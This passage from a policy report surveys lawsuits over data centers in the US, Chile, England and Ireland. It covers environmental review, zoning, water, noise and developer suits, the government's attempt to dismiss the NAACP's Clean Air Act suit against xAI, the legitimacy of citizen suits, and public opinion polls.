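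Residents of Farmington, Minnesota, brought one of the earliest suits of the current wave in November 2024, opposing the developer Tract's plan to put 12 data centers on about 340 acres that include a former golf course, according to MPR News' *Farmington residents sue city over proposed data center* (2024). Judge Perzel declined to dismiss the case. The city still believes its plan and zoning allow data centers there, but nobody has applied to build a specific one, according to its *Farmington Technology Park Project* page. The lawsuit may be discouraging applicants, or Tract may not have found a tenant.

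Two other groups lost their lawsuits in 2026 without stopping a data center. In Sangamon County, Illinois, opponents sought judicial review of the county board's April decision to allow a hyperscale (very large) data center in Talkington Township. Circuit Judge Adam Giganti dismissed their suit on November 6 (Raju, 2026, *Judge dismisses data center lawsuit*), so the zoning remains in force.

In Uinta County, Wyoming, residents challenged the permit for a project near Evanston that Prometheus Hyperscale, the developer, calls its flagship. The judge dismissed their petition in August because they had not shown how the approval harmed them (Manchester, 2026, *Judge dismisses citizens’ request for data center permit review*). They therefore lacked standing, whereas the Minnesota Court of Appeals found that MCEA had standing in Faribault before it considered the city's study. People who object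 to a data center on general grounds may never get a hearing on whether the county followed its own rules. A group with experienced lawyers is less likely to leave out the specific harm it needs to show.

Some opponents sue for information. In Wisconsin, Midwest Environmental Advocates sued the state's utility regulator for refusing to release data on how much electricity Meta's AI campus will use. Residents of Festus, Missouri, filed a 12-count complaint under the state's open meetings law. According to Business Law Today, they allege that city officials held private briefings and released a 29-page development agreement on a Friday for a vote the following Monday. If the residents win, they would get documents or a new vote. The Wisconsin data could be useful beyond that case, since AI companies seldom publish how much power individual sites use.

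### Water contamination

Amazon agreed to pay $20.5 million, the largest known payment to a data center's neighbors, to settle a class action over nitrate in wells in eastern Oregon. Nitrate is especially dangerous to infants. The residents alleged that cooling water from Amazon's data centers, with its nitrates concentrated by evaporation, had made the contamination worse. Farms had been polluting the same groundwater for decades, and Amazon denied contributing. A federal judge gave the settlement preliminary approval on June 12, 2026.

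The money will go into a fund to improve class members' access to clean drinking water. The settlement does not require them to prove how much of the nitrate came from Amazon, which would have been difficult at trial. The payment is small for Amazon, equal to about half a day of what Anthropic pays SpaceX for computing at Colossus 1.

One of the claims was a citizen suit under the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act, the main federal waste law, which lets people sue anyone whose waste may present "an imminent and substantial endangerment" to health or the environment. Unlike a suit under section 304 of the Clean Air Act, this kind of claim does not require a missing permit or a broken limit, so it could apply to a data center that has its permits and meets its limits. Plaintiffs still need evidence connecting the waste to the danger. The plaintiffs in this case also brought negligence,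 trespass and private nuisance claims under Oregon law, which allow damages.

More water cases are coming. In May 2026, landowners in Georgia sent a notice of intent to sue under the Clean Water Act over muddy runoff from more than 350 acres that a data center developer had cleared. In Virginia, a marine business and its co-plaintiff allege that an Amazon data center has caused brown water, worse air, noise and constant flashes of blue light. Another Georgia family complained that construction had damaged its well. The complaint drew Congress's attention but had not led to a lawsuit by the time of the WilmerHale survey.

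### Noise

Noise is the most common complaint in suits by people who already live beside a data center. In May 2026 residents filed proposed class actions over computing facilities in Vineland, New Jersey, and Dowagiac, Michigan, on behalf of households within roughly a mile of each. Markley also faces a proposed class action in Lowell. The plaintiffs usually claim private nuisance, public nuisance and negligence. They want damages and an order to reduce the noise, and some also want the company to pay for medical monitoring.

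None of these cases had reached trial by the summer of 2026, so the best evidence of how they might end comes from disputes over cryptocurrency mines, which also run racks of computers and loud fans around the clock. A Texas court let neighbors of a mine in Hood County proceed with their nuisance claims. In Tennessee, an earlier dispute over a noisy mine ended with a negotiated shutdown, according to WilmerHale. That is a better result than most plaintiffs in this section have obtained, but a crypto mine is much cheaper to move than a hyperscale data center.

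The companies will argue that the noise is reasonable. In a nuisance case, the court can weigh how useful the facility is, whether it complies with local noise limits, and whether the neighbors moved in after it opened. As in the Southaven noise case, the companies can also argue that the households' complaints differ too much for a class action.

Noise is also one of the easier problems to fix. Developers can enclose the generators, put shrouds on the fans and build farther from homes, all without giving up any compute. WilmerHale recommends such measures to its clients to reduce their risk of being sued, so these cases may make new data centers quieter before any jury has awarded damages.

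### Developers against local governments

Developers also sue, mostly to challenge moratoriums. They argue that a town has exceeded its powers under state law, skipped a required notice or hearing, or taken their property without compensation. Their procedural arguments resemble those of the residents in Prince William County.

Imperial Valley Computer Manufacturing won such a case three weeks before it lost the one over environmental review. The county had adopted its freeze under a California law that allows emergency zoning measures. On August 21, in Imperial County Superior Court's *Tentative Decision* (2026), Judge Jeffrey Jones wrote that the law requires a finding that approvals would cause a current and immediate threat to health, safety or welfare. The county's first ordinance said only that approvals "may result" in development that conflicted with rules the county was considering.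 The second was more definite about the conflict but still did not identify a harm.

The county lost mainly because of how it wrote the ordinances. Jones said he would not have second-guessed specific facts about a threat if the county had stated them. He also refused to order the county to process the company's applications in any particular way, and he did not decide which zoning rules applied to them. The company had defeated the freeze but still had no permit. In a statement, Imperial County (2026) said it respected the ruling and that a new advisory committee would continue working on data center policy.

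On October 6 the supervisors reinstated the freeze, and two of them, Jesus Eduardo Escobar and Martha Cardenas-Singh, called for a special election on data centers (Suzuki, 2026, *Two Imperial County supervisors press for special election on data centers*). Anderholt's ruling may have made the freeze easier to defend, since he had found evidence of significant harm from one of the pending projects. His order covers only that project, while the freeze also applies to the others.

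Smaller governments may give way sooner. Lowell's city council voted unanimously in March 2026 to ban new and expanded data centers for 360 days. Markley sued, and the city agreed to let the company proceed with expansion plans that predated the ban. The expansion is now on hold only because of the separate case over its state approval. Arnold & Porter report that other suits, including one in Hill County, Texas, have led local governments to rescind moratoriums or settle.

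Eagan was the first city in Minnesota to adopt a data center moratorium, and Eagan Capital, which owns a data center there, sued the city in June. The company says the city had no authority to impose the one-year ban and wants $50,000 in damages, according to MPR News' *Lawsuit filed against city of Eagan over one-year data center moratorium* (2026). Even if a city can afford damages of that size, it may not want to pay the legal fees.

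Developers also sue when a local government refuses permission. The board of Saline Township, a farming community in Michigan, voted in September 2025 against rezoning land for a data center. The developer, Related Digital, sued within days and accused the township of unlawfully excluding a legitimate land use. The township settled the next month, before any judge had ruled on the merits, and let the project go ahead in return for conditions and payments to local causes. OpenAI and Oracle plan to use the site, which will draw about 1.4 gigawatts. This case probably involves the most compute of any in this section.

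Rucci's company has sued the City of Imperial in federal court, accusing officials of retaliating against it in violation of the First Amendment. Residents who persuade a council to resist a data center therefore need the council to have enough money to defend itself. Saline Township's board voted the way many residents wanted and then had to decide whether to risk its small budget on a trial.

### Chile, England and Ireland

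Opponents in other countries have also relied mainly on environmental review. In Chile, Google won approval in 2020 for a data center in Cerrillos, part of Santiago. Its cooling system could have drawn up to 169 liters of groundwater a second, or about 14.6 million liters a day, during a long drought. That is roughly seven times Arnold & Porter's figure for a large American data center. Local residents campaigned against it for years. In February 2024 an environmental court partly reversed the approval and told the authorities to consider how climate change would affect the aquifer.

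Google had already offered to switch to air cooling, and that September it announced that it would abandon the existing permit and restart the permitting process with the new design. This gave the residents the data center they had asked for, one that would not use their water. Air cooling generally uses more electricity, so the change may have shifted some of the burden from the aquifer to the power grid.

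In England, a local council refused permission for a data center on a former landfill near Iver, west of London, but the national government overruled it in 2025. Two campaign groups, Foxglove and Global Action Plan, went to court because the government had not required an environmental impact assessment. In January 2026 ministers conceded that they had made an error in deciding not to require one and that the permission should be quashed. Quashing a permission sends the application back to the same government for a new decision.

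In an older Irish case, opponents lost in court but still kept Apple from building a data center. Apple announced the €850 million project at Athenry, in County Galway, in February 2015. The planning board approved it in 2016, and the High Court rejected residents' challenges in October 2017. The residents were still seeking to appeal when Apple dropped the project in May 2018, blaming delays in the approval process. Apple did build a similar center in Denmark that it had announced on the same day.

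### What a win delivers

| Route | What plaintiffs can win | Best result so far | What happened to the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental review | A pause and a new study | Imperial County, September 2026 | The county may not process permits until it finishes the review |
| Zoning and notice | A void approval | Prince William County, 2026 | Developers need a successful appeal or a new vote |
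| Open records | Documents or a new vote | None yet | Continues in the meantime |
| Water contamination | Money, and sometimes a cleanup | $20.5 million from Amazon | Data centers keep running |
| Noise | Damages and quieter equipment | A negotiated shutdown in Tennessee | Most facilities keep running |
| Developers' suits | An end to a moratorium, or a deal | Saline Township, 2025 | Goes ahead with conditions |

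No court in these cases has permanently banned a data center. Where a project ended, the company chose to withdraw, as Apple did in Athenry. A pause can lead a company to withdraw, but its effect depends on how badly the company needs that site. Ryan can wait for a ruling in Pine Island because Google, its tenant, has many other data centers. A developer with one site and no tenant yet may run out of money first, as may happen to the company in Imperial County.

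Review and zoning suits are the most useful to residents who want no data center at all, but residents have to file them before construction starts. Noise and water suits are more useful to people who already live next to a data center, and they can bring compensation, which review suits never do. In the NAACP's suit against xAI, a judge could shut down equipment that is already running, but only until the company gets its permit.

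### Race and poverty in the claims

Few of the plaintiffs have made race or poverty part of their legal case. Business Law Today sorts the current suits into zoning and environmental review, open records, nuisance and property damage, and air pollution. It has no separate category for civil rights, which is unsurprising because the Supreme Court ended private suits over disparate impact in 2001.

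The subject comes up more often outside court. Kathia Olivas, a 22-year-old substitute teacher who lives a few blocks from the Imperial data center site and organizes against the project, told KPBS that the developers "see us as easy to exploit." Local leaders worry about the burden on a "rural, working class community", according to Pleasanton Weekly, and residents have collected signatures for a referendum to ban data centers in the county. Yet the winning argument, that the county had split one project into pieces, did not depend on the residents' race or income.

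The Oregon case also has an environmental justice side that is absent from its legal claims. Many of the people who depend on those wells are Latino, and many work on nearby farms or in food plants. By contrast, the disputes in Minnesota, Virginia, Illinois and Wyoming have mostly been about noise, emissions, notice and farmland, and the Prince William plaintiffs live in one of the country's wealthier counties.

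Leaving race out of a lawsuit gives plaintiffs a large advantage, because they do not have to prove what officials intended. But even if they win, the choice of the next site goes unexamined. Anderholt ordered the county to study the data center's effects, and that study may cover the neighbors' income and ethnicity, but he did not have to ask whether the company had chosen Imperial because its residents were poor and Latino.

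## Whether governments can block or weaken these suits

The plaintiffs in Imperial County and Minnesota mostly had to beat a local government and a developer. In Southaven, the NAACP also has to beat the federal government, which says it can end a Clean Air Act citizen suit whenever it objects to one. A government victory could also affect citizen suits under other pollution laws. Federal officials have weakened other kinds of suits by narrowing environmental review, loosening permit rules and dropping their environmental justice policies.

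### The Justice Department's claim to a veto

On June 15, 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice asked Judge Brown to let the government join *NAACP v. xAI* as a plaintiff and then to dismiss the whole case with prejudice, which would bar the NAACP from bringing the same claims again. The government had never before joined a citizen suit against a private company to argue that the suit must end, according to *A Legal Challenge with Major Implications for Citizen Suits*, a note from Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program.

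Section 304 allows the government to join a citizen suit "as a matter of right at any time", and the department says that anyone who joins by right has the same status as the original plaintiff. Under the federal rules of procedure, a plaintiff can drop a case without the judge's permission until the defendant files an answer or asks for summary judgment, and xAI had done neither. The department concluded that it could drop the case despite the NAACP's objection.

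Plaintiffs can normally drop only their own claims, so the department also has to show that the government has authority over the NAACP's claims. It cites the rules that private plaintiffs must give notice and that the government may review any settlement. It infers from these rules that Congress meant private plaintiffs only to fill gaps in enforcement, and that the government may leave a gap on purpose.

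The rest of the argument comes from Article II of the Constitution, which gives the executive power to the president and requires the president to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed". The department reasons that this power includes deciding not to sue. It also considers collecting fines for the Treasury a core executive job, so section 304 might be unconstitutional if it let a private group seek those fines over the president's objection. Courts prefer to read statutes to avoid such doubts, so the department asked Brown to read section 304 as including a veto. xAI went further and argued that the citizen suit clause is unconstitutional.

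The main difficulty is that the government can already stop a citizen suit by suing the polluter itself, under the diligent prosecution bar. Harvard EELP notes that the department barely explains how this bar could also protect a government that has decided to do nothing. Under Section 304, a judgment in a citizen suit does not bind the United States unless it is a party. However the NAACP's case ended, the EPA would therefore keep all its own powers over xAI and lose only the ability to ensure that no one enforces the law against the company.

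The law firm Greenberg Traurig raises a different problem. Enforcement discretion usually means deciding what to do about a violation, but neither the EPA nor Mississippi told xAI that it needed a permit. If the EPA formally decided that xAI didn't need one, opponents could challenge that decision in court, and if it made no formal decision, a judge has less reason to defer to the agency.

### Polansky and whose claim it is

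The department's best precedent is *United States ex rel. Polansky v. Executive Health Resources*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2023. Jesse Polansky, a doctor, had accused a company of helping hospitals overcharge Medicare. He sued under the False Claims Act, which lets whistleblowers sue over fraud against the government and keep a share of what they recover. The government declined to take part at first, but years later it joined the case and asked to dismiss it over his objection. The Court ruled 8-1 that the government could have the case dismissed.

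The law professor Steve Vladeck thinks the comparison with whistleblower suits fails. A whistleblower sues in the government's name to recover the government's money for an injury to the government, so the government is taking back its own claim when it drops the case. The NAACP sued in its own name over pollution that its members breathe. The False Claims Act also explicitly lets the government dismiss a case over the whistleblower's objection, and the Clean Air Act has no such provision.

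Vladeck's reply works better for the injunction than for the penalties. An order to control the turbines would directly help the people downwind, but the penalties would go to the Treasury, so that part of the case looks more like the government's. The department accepts that Congress can let people sue for their own losses, as workers do under civil rights law and businesses do under antitrust law, but it objects to private plaintiffs suing for fines that go to the government.

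Vladeck doubts the theory would stop there, because a worker who sues over discrimination is also enforcing a federal law. The department's line between personal losses and public fines seems workable, but the department did not follow it in its motion. It also asked Brown to dismiss the injunction claim, arguing that a right to dismiss must cover the entire case.

A court could let the government end the penalty claims and allow the rest of the suit to continue. In Southaven, the plaintiffs would lose little leverage, since the injunction is the remedy xAI has reason to fear. This would do more harm to suits like the one against Exxon, in which the penalty was the main result.

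Congress considered and rejected a similar split in 1990. According to Moltzen, the proposed amendment would have let the head of the EPA join a citizen suit and take over the penalty claims from the private plaintiff. Brown gave this history little weight, reasoning that it showed at most that some members of that Congress thought the law did not already give the EPA this power.

### The rulings of October 2026

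The government made two procedural mistakes before Brown ruled. Section 304 gives the right to join a case to the EPA's administrator, but the Justice Department did not include Administrator Lee Zeldin in its motion until July. *EPA joins DOJ's legal defense of Musk's xAI* (Kanu and Wittenberg, 2026) called the omission an apparent mistake. Then, on September 18, the department appealed before Brown had issued a written decision, calling her silence a "constructive denial", according to The Dispute Index. Earthjustice reports that the Fifth Circuit refused to pause the case because she had not yet ruled. The refusal is therefore weak evidence of what the appeals court thinks of the veto.

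On October 19, Brown ruled that the government could join the case but not dismiss it. She found no "fairly possible" reading of the Clean Air Act that gave the government a veto, so there was no ambiguity to resolve in its favor. She also said she did not share its constitutional doubts. In her view, Congress wanted people to be able to sue even when federal and state officials decline to enforce the Act "for whatever reason", as quoted in *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI*. She called the national security evidence irrelevant to the motion.

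On October 23 the government filed a claim against the NAACP in the same case. It asks Brown to declare that the suit "cannot proceed against the objection of the United States" and to make the NAACP pay the government's costs. Brown had rejected this argument four days earlier. The new claim may still help the government, because a ruling on it could be easier to appeal before trial than a refusal to dismiss the suit.

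A week later Brown rejected xAI's own constitutional challenge. The company had argued that the NAACP was "stepping into the shoes of the government", as a brief quoted by MLex put it, and that Congress cannot give government power to a private group. Brown answered that citizen suit plaintiffs sue in their own names over harm to themselves, so "they are not exercising the federal government's executive power", as Stan reports. She also held that section 304 allows the NAACP to sue, over xAI's objection that the group was suing on behalf of its members.

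As of early November, the judge had not ruled on the government's new claim. Harvard EELP found in June that no court had accepted the department's central argument, and Vladeck writes that trial courts have consistently rejected Article II challenges to citizen suits.

#### What the higher courts might do

The Fifth Circuit may be more sympathetic to the government. In the Exxon case, eight of its 17 judges signed an opinion warning that citizen suits could "usurp" the executive branch's main responsibility for prosecuting. Seven others saw no Article II problem, but one of their three reasons was that the federal government supported that suit, and it opposes the one in Southaven. However, the full court held in a 2001 whistleblower case that Article II does not make government lawsuits the only way to enforce federal law. The department says that ruling doesn't apply because whistleblower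 suits are older than the Constitution and the government can dismiss them.

The Supreme Court has left the question open since *Laidlaw*, its 2000 ruling on penalties. Justice Anthony Kennedy joined the majority but wrote separately that private suits for public fines raised "difficult and fundamental questions" under Article II. He left them for a later case because nobody had argued the point. In dissent, Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that the ruling turned a private group into a "self-appointed mini-EPA". The department concedes that *Laidlaw* binds Brown, but it has reserved the right to argue later that the Court got it wrong.

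Several current justices have shown interest in related questions. In *Polansky*, Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting, and Justice Brett Kavanaugh, joined by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, raised doubts about private plaintiffs who litigate for the government, according to *DOJ Argues for Executive Control Over Citizen Suits*, an analysis by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond. David Adelman, whose counts of citizen suits appear earlier in this report, told the Associated Press that he would once have put such challenges' chance of success near zero but now considers success "not implausible" (Phillis 2026, *Waiting 26 years ‘for this shoe to drop’*).

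The Court has also turned down chances to limit citizen suits. In June 2025 it refused to hear an industry appeal under the Clean Water Act, even though the government's top Supreme Court lawyer had urged it to take the case, as the National Law Review notes. The appeal concerned whether citizens can enforce state permit conditions stricter than federal law, a much narrower question than whether they can sue over the president's objection.

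### Challenges that end suits without a ruling

Other defendants are also making the constitutional argument. Phillis counted four pending cases in August 2026. The Pacific Legal Foundation, the law firm representing the West Virginia graphite maker, has also defended two small Tennessee cities that the environmental group Tennessee Riverkeeper sued over sewage.

In Pacific Legal Foundation's *TN Riverkeeper v. Luttrell PLF Memo in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025), lawyers for Luttrell, a city of about 1,000 residents, added an argument that the Justice Department did not make in Southaven. They said that anyone who wields significant government authority on a continuing basis must be properly appointed. Riverkeeper withdrew its suit within weeks. In 2026 the foundation tried again for Springfield, a town of about 19,000. By the foundation's account, Riverkeeper dropped that case in August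 rather than respond to the constitutional challenge.

Riverkeeper's suit against Springfield was its 31st under the Clean Water Act since 2010. A group that sues this often has good reason to drop one sewage case if pursuing it might set a precedent that ends all the others. The case then ends without a ruling on whether the defendant polluted illegally.

The foundation ultimately wants a court to rule that citizen suits are unconstitutional. This tactic doesn't achieve that, but it makes these suits harder for small groups, since any defendant can now turn an ordinary pollution case into an expensive constitutional one. The NAACP could answer such a challenge because two well-staffed law firms were representing it for free.

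### Environmental review after Seven County

A veto over citizen suits would not affect cases about environmental review, but the Supreme Court had already made challenges to federal reviews harder to win. In *Seven County* (2025), a case about a Utah railway, all eight participating justices sided with a federal board that had written a review of more than 3,600 pages.

Justice Kavanaugh wrote that NEPA's goal is "to inform agency decisionmaking, not to paralyze it". The Court excused the board from studying separate oil projects and told judges to give agencies "substantial deference" on what to study and in how much detail. It also said that judges need not cancel an approval over a flawed review unless a better one might have changed the agency's decision.

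The point about flawed reviews may hurt opponents of data centers most. They usually win delay in a review case, but they get none if the approval stays in force while the agency fixes its study. An agency that approves a data center could also argue that a gas plant another company builds to power it is a separate project.

Federal review has shrunk in other ways. In 2025 the White House's Council on Environmental Quality withdrew the NEPA rules that had applied across the government since the 1970s, leaving each agency to follow its own. Under a law passed that July, a developer can pay 125% of the cost of a review to get a full study within a year.

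None of this binds state courts applying state law. The rulings against Faribault and Imperial County both came more than a year after *Seven County*. Agencies also still can't skip the analysis altogether, as the federal appeals board's decision on the Nevada data center shows.

### Faster permits and federal land

In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14318 to speed up permits for data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI. It tells agencies to look for categories of work they can exempt from detailed NEPA review, and to presume that federal funding for less than half of a project's cost does not trigger NEPA.

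The order makes large data centers eligible for FAST-41, a federal fast-track program that sets timetables for agencies and can limit lawsuits. Opponents of a fully covered project have two years to challenge a federal approval, instead of the usual six, and a judge considering an injunction must weigh the possible loss of jobs. These limits apply to suits over federal approvals, so they wouldn't have protected xAI, whose problem is a missing permit.

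The EPA's changes matter more for cases like Southaven. In September 2025 the agency said it would let companies start building the parts of a site that don't emit pollution before they have a preconstruction permit, and that it would write a rule allowing this. Opponents would lose the best time to act, which is before anything is built. If a finished building had no power, regulators would be under pressure to approve the turbines.

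The January 2026 turbine rule helped the NAACP by treating trailer-mounted turbines as stationary, but it also set looser nitrogen oxide limits for temporary turbines that stay on a site for up to two years. Citizen suits can enforce only existing rules, so an administration that can't veto a suit can still weaken future ones by relaxing the rules they would enforce. It has to take public comment first, and opponents can challenge the new rule in court.

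Executive Order 14318 also promotes data centers on federal land. In 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its sites for them, in Idaho, Kentucky, South Carolina and Tennessee. Local zoning generally does not bind the federal government on its own land, so neighbors could lose the ability to bring zoning suits, the most common kind against data centers. They could sue under NEPA instead, because leasing federal land to a developer normally requires a NEPA review, but after *Seven County* they would probably be worse off.

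### The end of federal environmental justice policy

On his second day in office in 2025, Trump revoked President Clinton's 1994 order on environmental justice. The EPA then took down EJScreen, an online map that combined pollution data with residents' race and income, and announced that it would close its environmental justice offices. Outside groups have put copies of the map back online.

Neighbors of data centers lost legal protection when the federal government abandoned enforcement of disparate impact rules, since only federal agencies could still enforce them. In April 2025 Trump told agencies to stop enforcing the rules as far as the law allows, and in December the Justice Department repealed its own version. A civil rights complaint like the one that pressured Shintech in Convent, Louisiana, would have little chance today.

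The withdrawal also extends to ordinary pollution cases. In March 2025 the Justice Department dropped a Clean Air Act suit against Denka, which makes synthetic rubber near an elementary school in Louisiana's Cancer Alley. The department presented the decision as part of ending diversity programs, although the suit concerned emissions of a chemical that the EPA considers a likely carcinogen. Residents near such plants now depend more on citizen suits, while the department is trying to gain control over those suits.

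### What would survive under state law

If the Supreme Court accepted the Article II argument, suits under state law would continue, because that argument concerns only the president's power to enforce federal law. Zoning and public notice cases would be unaffected, as would reviews under laws like California's. Michigan and Minnesota laws have let residents sue to protect air and water from pollution since the early 1970s.

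Neighbors could still sue for nuisance. In 2015 a federal appeals court let people in Kentucky sue a whiskey maker whose alcohol vapors fed a black fungus on their homes, even though the Clean Air Act also regulated the vapors. The Southaven noise case is also a nuisance suit. According to Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Sued Over Data Center Plant's 'Intrusive' Noises*, the residents say the plant has lowered the value of their homes and their quality of life. Even the Justice Department agrees that people can sue over personal losses like these.

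Nuisance law is a weaker tool against air pollution than section 304. A neighbor suing for nuisance has to prove that the turbines caused real harm, while the NAACP has to prove that a permit is missing. Courts also generally apply the law of the state where the pollution starts, so Tennessee residents under the Southaven plume would have to rely on Mississippi law.

New Jersey has gone furthest toward replacing the federal civil rights route. Under a 2020 law, regulators must refuse permits for certain new facilities, including major sources of air pollution, if the facilities would add disproportionately to the burden on a poor or minority community and serve no compelling public interest there. The Camden residents who fought the cement plant had wanted much the same from the state. The law would cover a data center with a large enough gas plant.

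These protections are weakest in some of the places that need them most. Mississippi has no general environmental review law like California's, and its regulator has consistently sided with xAI. Laura Thoms of Earthjustice told Phillis that places with weak state protections would become "sacrifice zones" without citizen suits, though states like Texas and Louisiana already see few such suits.

### What Congress could change

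Vladeck suggests amending section 304 to say that the government's right to join a citizen suit does not include a right to dismiss it, and that a decision not to enforce the law does not block a private suit. Congress could add the same language to the other pollution laws. These amendments would defeat the department's reading of the statute, but not its constitutional argument, which no ordinary law can override.

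If the Supreme Court accepted the constitutional argument, Congress might still be able to save citizen suits by redesigning them. In its brief, the department objects mainly to private plaintiffs who seek money for the Treasury, which suggests that Congress could limit citizen suits to injunctions or let plaintiffs recover damages for their own losses. The second change might be worse for companies, because a neighbor who could collect damages under the Clean Air Act would have a stronger reason to sue than one who can only make xAI pay the government.

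Congress could give the government an explicit veto over these suits, as it did in the False Claims Act. In December 2025, the House passed the SPEED Act, which would restrict environmental review cases by giving opponents 150 days to challenge a federal approval and making it harder for judges to cancel one.

Environmental justice groups would gain most from reversing the Supreme Court's 2001 decision on disparate impact. Democrats have repeatedly introduced bills that would let private plaintiffs sue under Title VI without proving intentional discrimination. Such a law could apply even to a data center that has every permit it needs.

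## Whom the plaintiffs speak for

The Justice Department's bid to control citizen suits draws on the common complaint that nobody elected the plaintiffs. Whether that counts against the lawsuit depends on what makes a public decision legitimate.

### Authorization and contestation

A standard of authorization gives decisions to the people voters chose to make them. The philosopher Philip Pettit developed a standard of contestation in *Republicanism* (1997), which requires that people subject to a decision be able to challenge it effectively. Pettit also wants elections. In a later essay he compared voters to authors, who set the direction of policy, and challengers to editors, who can send a passage back. He worried that elections alone leave a group that keeps losing them at the mercy of officials.

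Pettit sets three conditions for effective contestation. Officials have to give reasons that someone could dispute, the people affected need a way to object, and an impartial body has to hear the objection and be able to act on it. In his view, objectors can still lose, as long as the decision took their interests into account.

If the standard is authorization, opposition from Mississippi's governor and the president's lawyers counts against the NAACP's suit. In its favor, Congress wrote the permit rule that the NAACP is enforcing, and most people in the polluted area live in Tennessee, so they never authorized the Mississippi officials who exempted the turbines.

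Some communities can stop a project without going to court because they can vote out the officials who decide on it. In Matthews, North Carolina, developers withdrew a proposed data center that would have funded half the city's budget. In *Angry town halls nationwide find a new villain* (Levy, 2026), the mayor says that messages from residents ran "999 to one against" and that anyone who voted for the project would have lost office. Residents of South Memphis can't vote in Mississippi, so they can't put the same pressure on officials there.

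The suit does better by Pettit's standard of contestation. Mississippi exempted the turbines without a hearing, and the lawsuit let residents dispute the state's reasons before a judge. xAI and the federal government have argued their side to the same judge, which matters because they are also subject to her decision. If the NAACP wins, xAI can still run a power plant once it has the permits. Pettit's standard would not support a series of review suits meant to exhaust a developer, which would be closer to a veto.

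The weak point is access, because most communities can't count on finding lawyers who will work for free.

### Supporters and opponents around the turbines

Elected officials from both parties in the region supported xAI's Memphis supercomputer when the company announced it in June 2024 (Dries, 2024, *Leaders, lawmakers applaud xAI plans for Memphis as ‘historic’*). That was more than a year before the first turbine reached Southaven, so their support is weak evidence of what they would have thought of the turbines. Mayor Paul Young has continued to welcome the "growth" and "economic opportunity" that he expects from data centers, and the Greater Memphis Chamber, a business group, has campaigned for the project. The local blog Smart City Memphis, a critic of xAI, wants the mayor to support his claims with actual job and salary figures.

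Opponents also have allies in elected office. Hardiman's *Community turns raucous against xAI at public hearing* reports that hundreds of people packed a high school gymnasium in Whitehaven, a mostly Black part of Memphis, largely to complain about the turbines. State representative Justin Pearson spoke to supporters afterward. The turnout shows how strongly some residents feel, but not what those who stayed home think.

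The plaintiffs are the national NAACP and its Mississippi State Conference. Robert Tipton Jr., a minister, leads the NAACP branch in DeSoto County, which includes Southaven. He has had the lung disease sarcoidosis for about 30 years and avoids smoke and fumes to manage it. He told Earthjustice that he wants strict guidelines and wants the company to follow them. Abre' Conner, who directs the national organization's environmental justice work, said the NAACP did not want Southaven "to be a model" for other data centers.

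Those aims are compatible for now, since both require pollution controls. They could conflict in settlement talks if the national organization held out for a ruling it could cite elsewhere. The aims of parents and civil rights lawyers conflicted in a similar way in the desegregation cases that Derrick Bell criticized.

Critics also question who funds the opposition. Foreign billionaires have given more than $39 million to the movement against AI data centers, according to an American Energy Institute report cited in Power 107's *Data center opposition more important than competition with China*. The institute promotes fossil fuels, and its figure covers the whole movement, not the Southaven case. It is fair to worry that donors can influence which towns get a lawyer, but the funding doesn't affect whether xAI had a permit.

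### What the polls show

Americans were divided over local data centers in late 2025, but most opposed them by the end of 2026. In a November 2025 YouGov survey of 1,000 people, 40% favored data centers in their area and 32% opposed them, according to Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026). A year later, Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* put opposition at 57%.

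Pollsters ask different questions, so polls that repeat their own wording are better evidence of a change in opinion. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that opposition rose from 49% to 61% in about four months. In Politico's *Data center backlash builds as midterms near* (2026), the share opposed to a data center within three miles of home rose from 28% in January to 50% in October.

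Poll wording makes a large difference. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports that 71% were opposed in a Gallup poll in March, about when Annenberg found 49%. Gallup's answer choices were only degrees of favoring and opposing, while a quarter of respondents to Annenberg's later survey said they neither supported nor opposed a local data center. The 71% therefore probably includes many people without a firm view.

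On November 3, 2026, people in 10 states also voted directly on data centers, in 47 local ballot measures. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) reports that the side that wanted restrictions won 46 of them, with 73% of roughly 260,000 votes. In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80% voted to overturn four rezonings that their council had approved. These were often places where opponents had already organized, so the margins overstate opposition elsewhere. But the results weaken the claim that a council's approval shows what its voters want.

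Permitting reformers argue that the people who benefit from AI never turn up at hearings. Pollsters do reach them. Annenberg found that 60% of heavy AI users opposed new data centers in their area, compared with 64% of people who had not used AI in the past month. Heavy users may want data centers built somewhere else. America Is All In (2026), a climate coalition, found that Americans narrowly supported data centers nationally but opposed them in their own communities.

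Only 8% of people who oppose data centers knew of one near their home, according to Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026). Most of the others would probably lack standing to sue, however strong their opinions.

The polls don't show majority support for an outright ban. ARI's *Data Center National Polling* (2026) asked registered voters about a project that disclosed its electricity use, paid for its own power infrastructure and went through a public review. On those terms, 58% would let it go ahead and 24% would stop it. ARI is an advocacy group that favors AI regulation, and the developer it described was unusually responsible. Still, the NAACP's demand that xAI get permits and install controls is closer to the conditional approval of the 58% than to the opposition of the 24%.

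By contrast, a plurality of the nearly 100 residents surveyed by the NAACP in Prince George's County, Maryland, opposed data centers there even if developers addressed some of their concerns, according to USC Dornsife's summary. The sample is small, but the result suggests that people who expect data centers in their community may be harder to satisfy than voters in general.

#### Race and income

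Gallup found no meaningful difference by race or income in total opposition to data centers. RealClearPolling's *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted* reports that no racial group supported a data center in its community in an Economist/YouGov poll. On this question, at least, the NAACP's position is in line with the views of white and wealthier Americans.

Income makes more difference to what people know and what they would accept. Pew Research Center's *Awareness of data centers varies by demographic, political group* (2026) reports how much people had heard about data centers. The University of Virginia National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) asked people who did not support a local data center what one-time tax rebate would change their minds. Gadget Review's *Working-Class Neighborhoods Are Resisting Data Centers* describes how the data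 scientist Geoff Holtzman matched proposed data centers with census data to see which neighborhoods resisted.

| Measure | Lower income | Higher income | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had heard "a lot" about data centers | 18% | 40% | Pew Research Center |
| Median rebate that would win support | $10,000 (household income under $75,000) | $50,000 (over $150,000) | National Security Institute |
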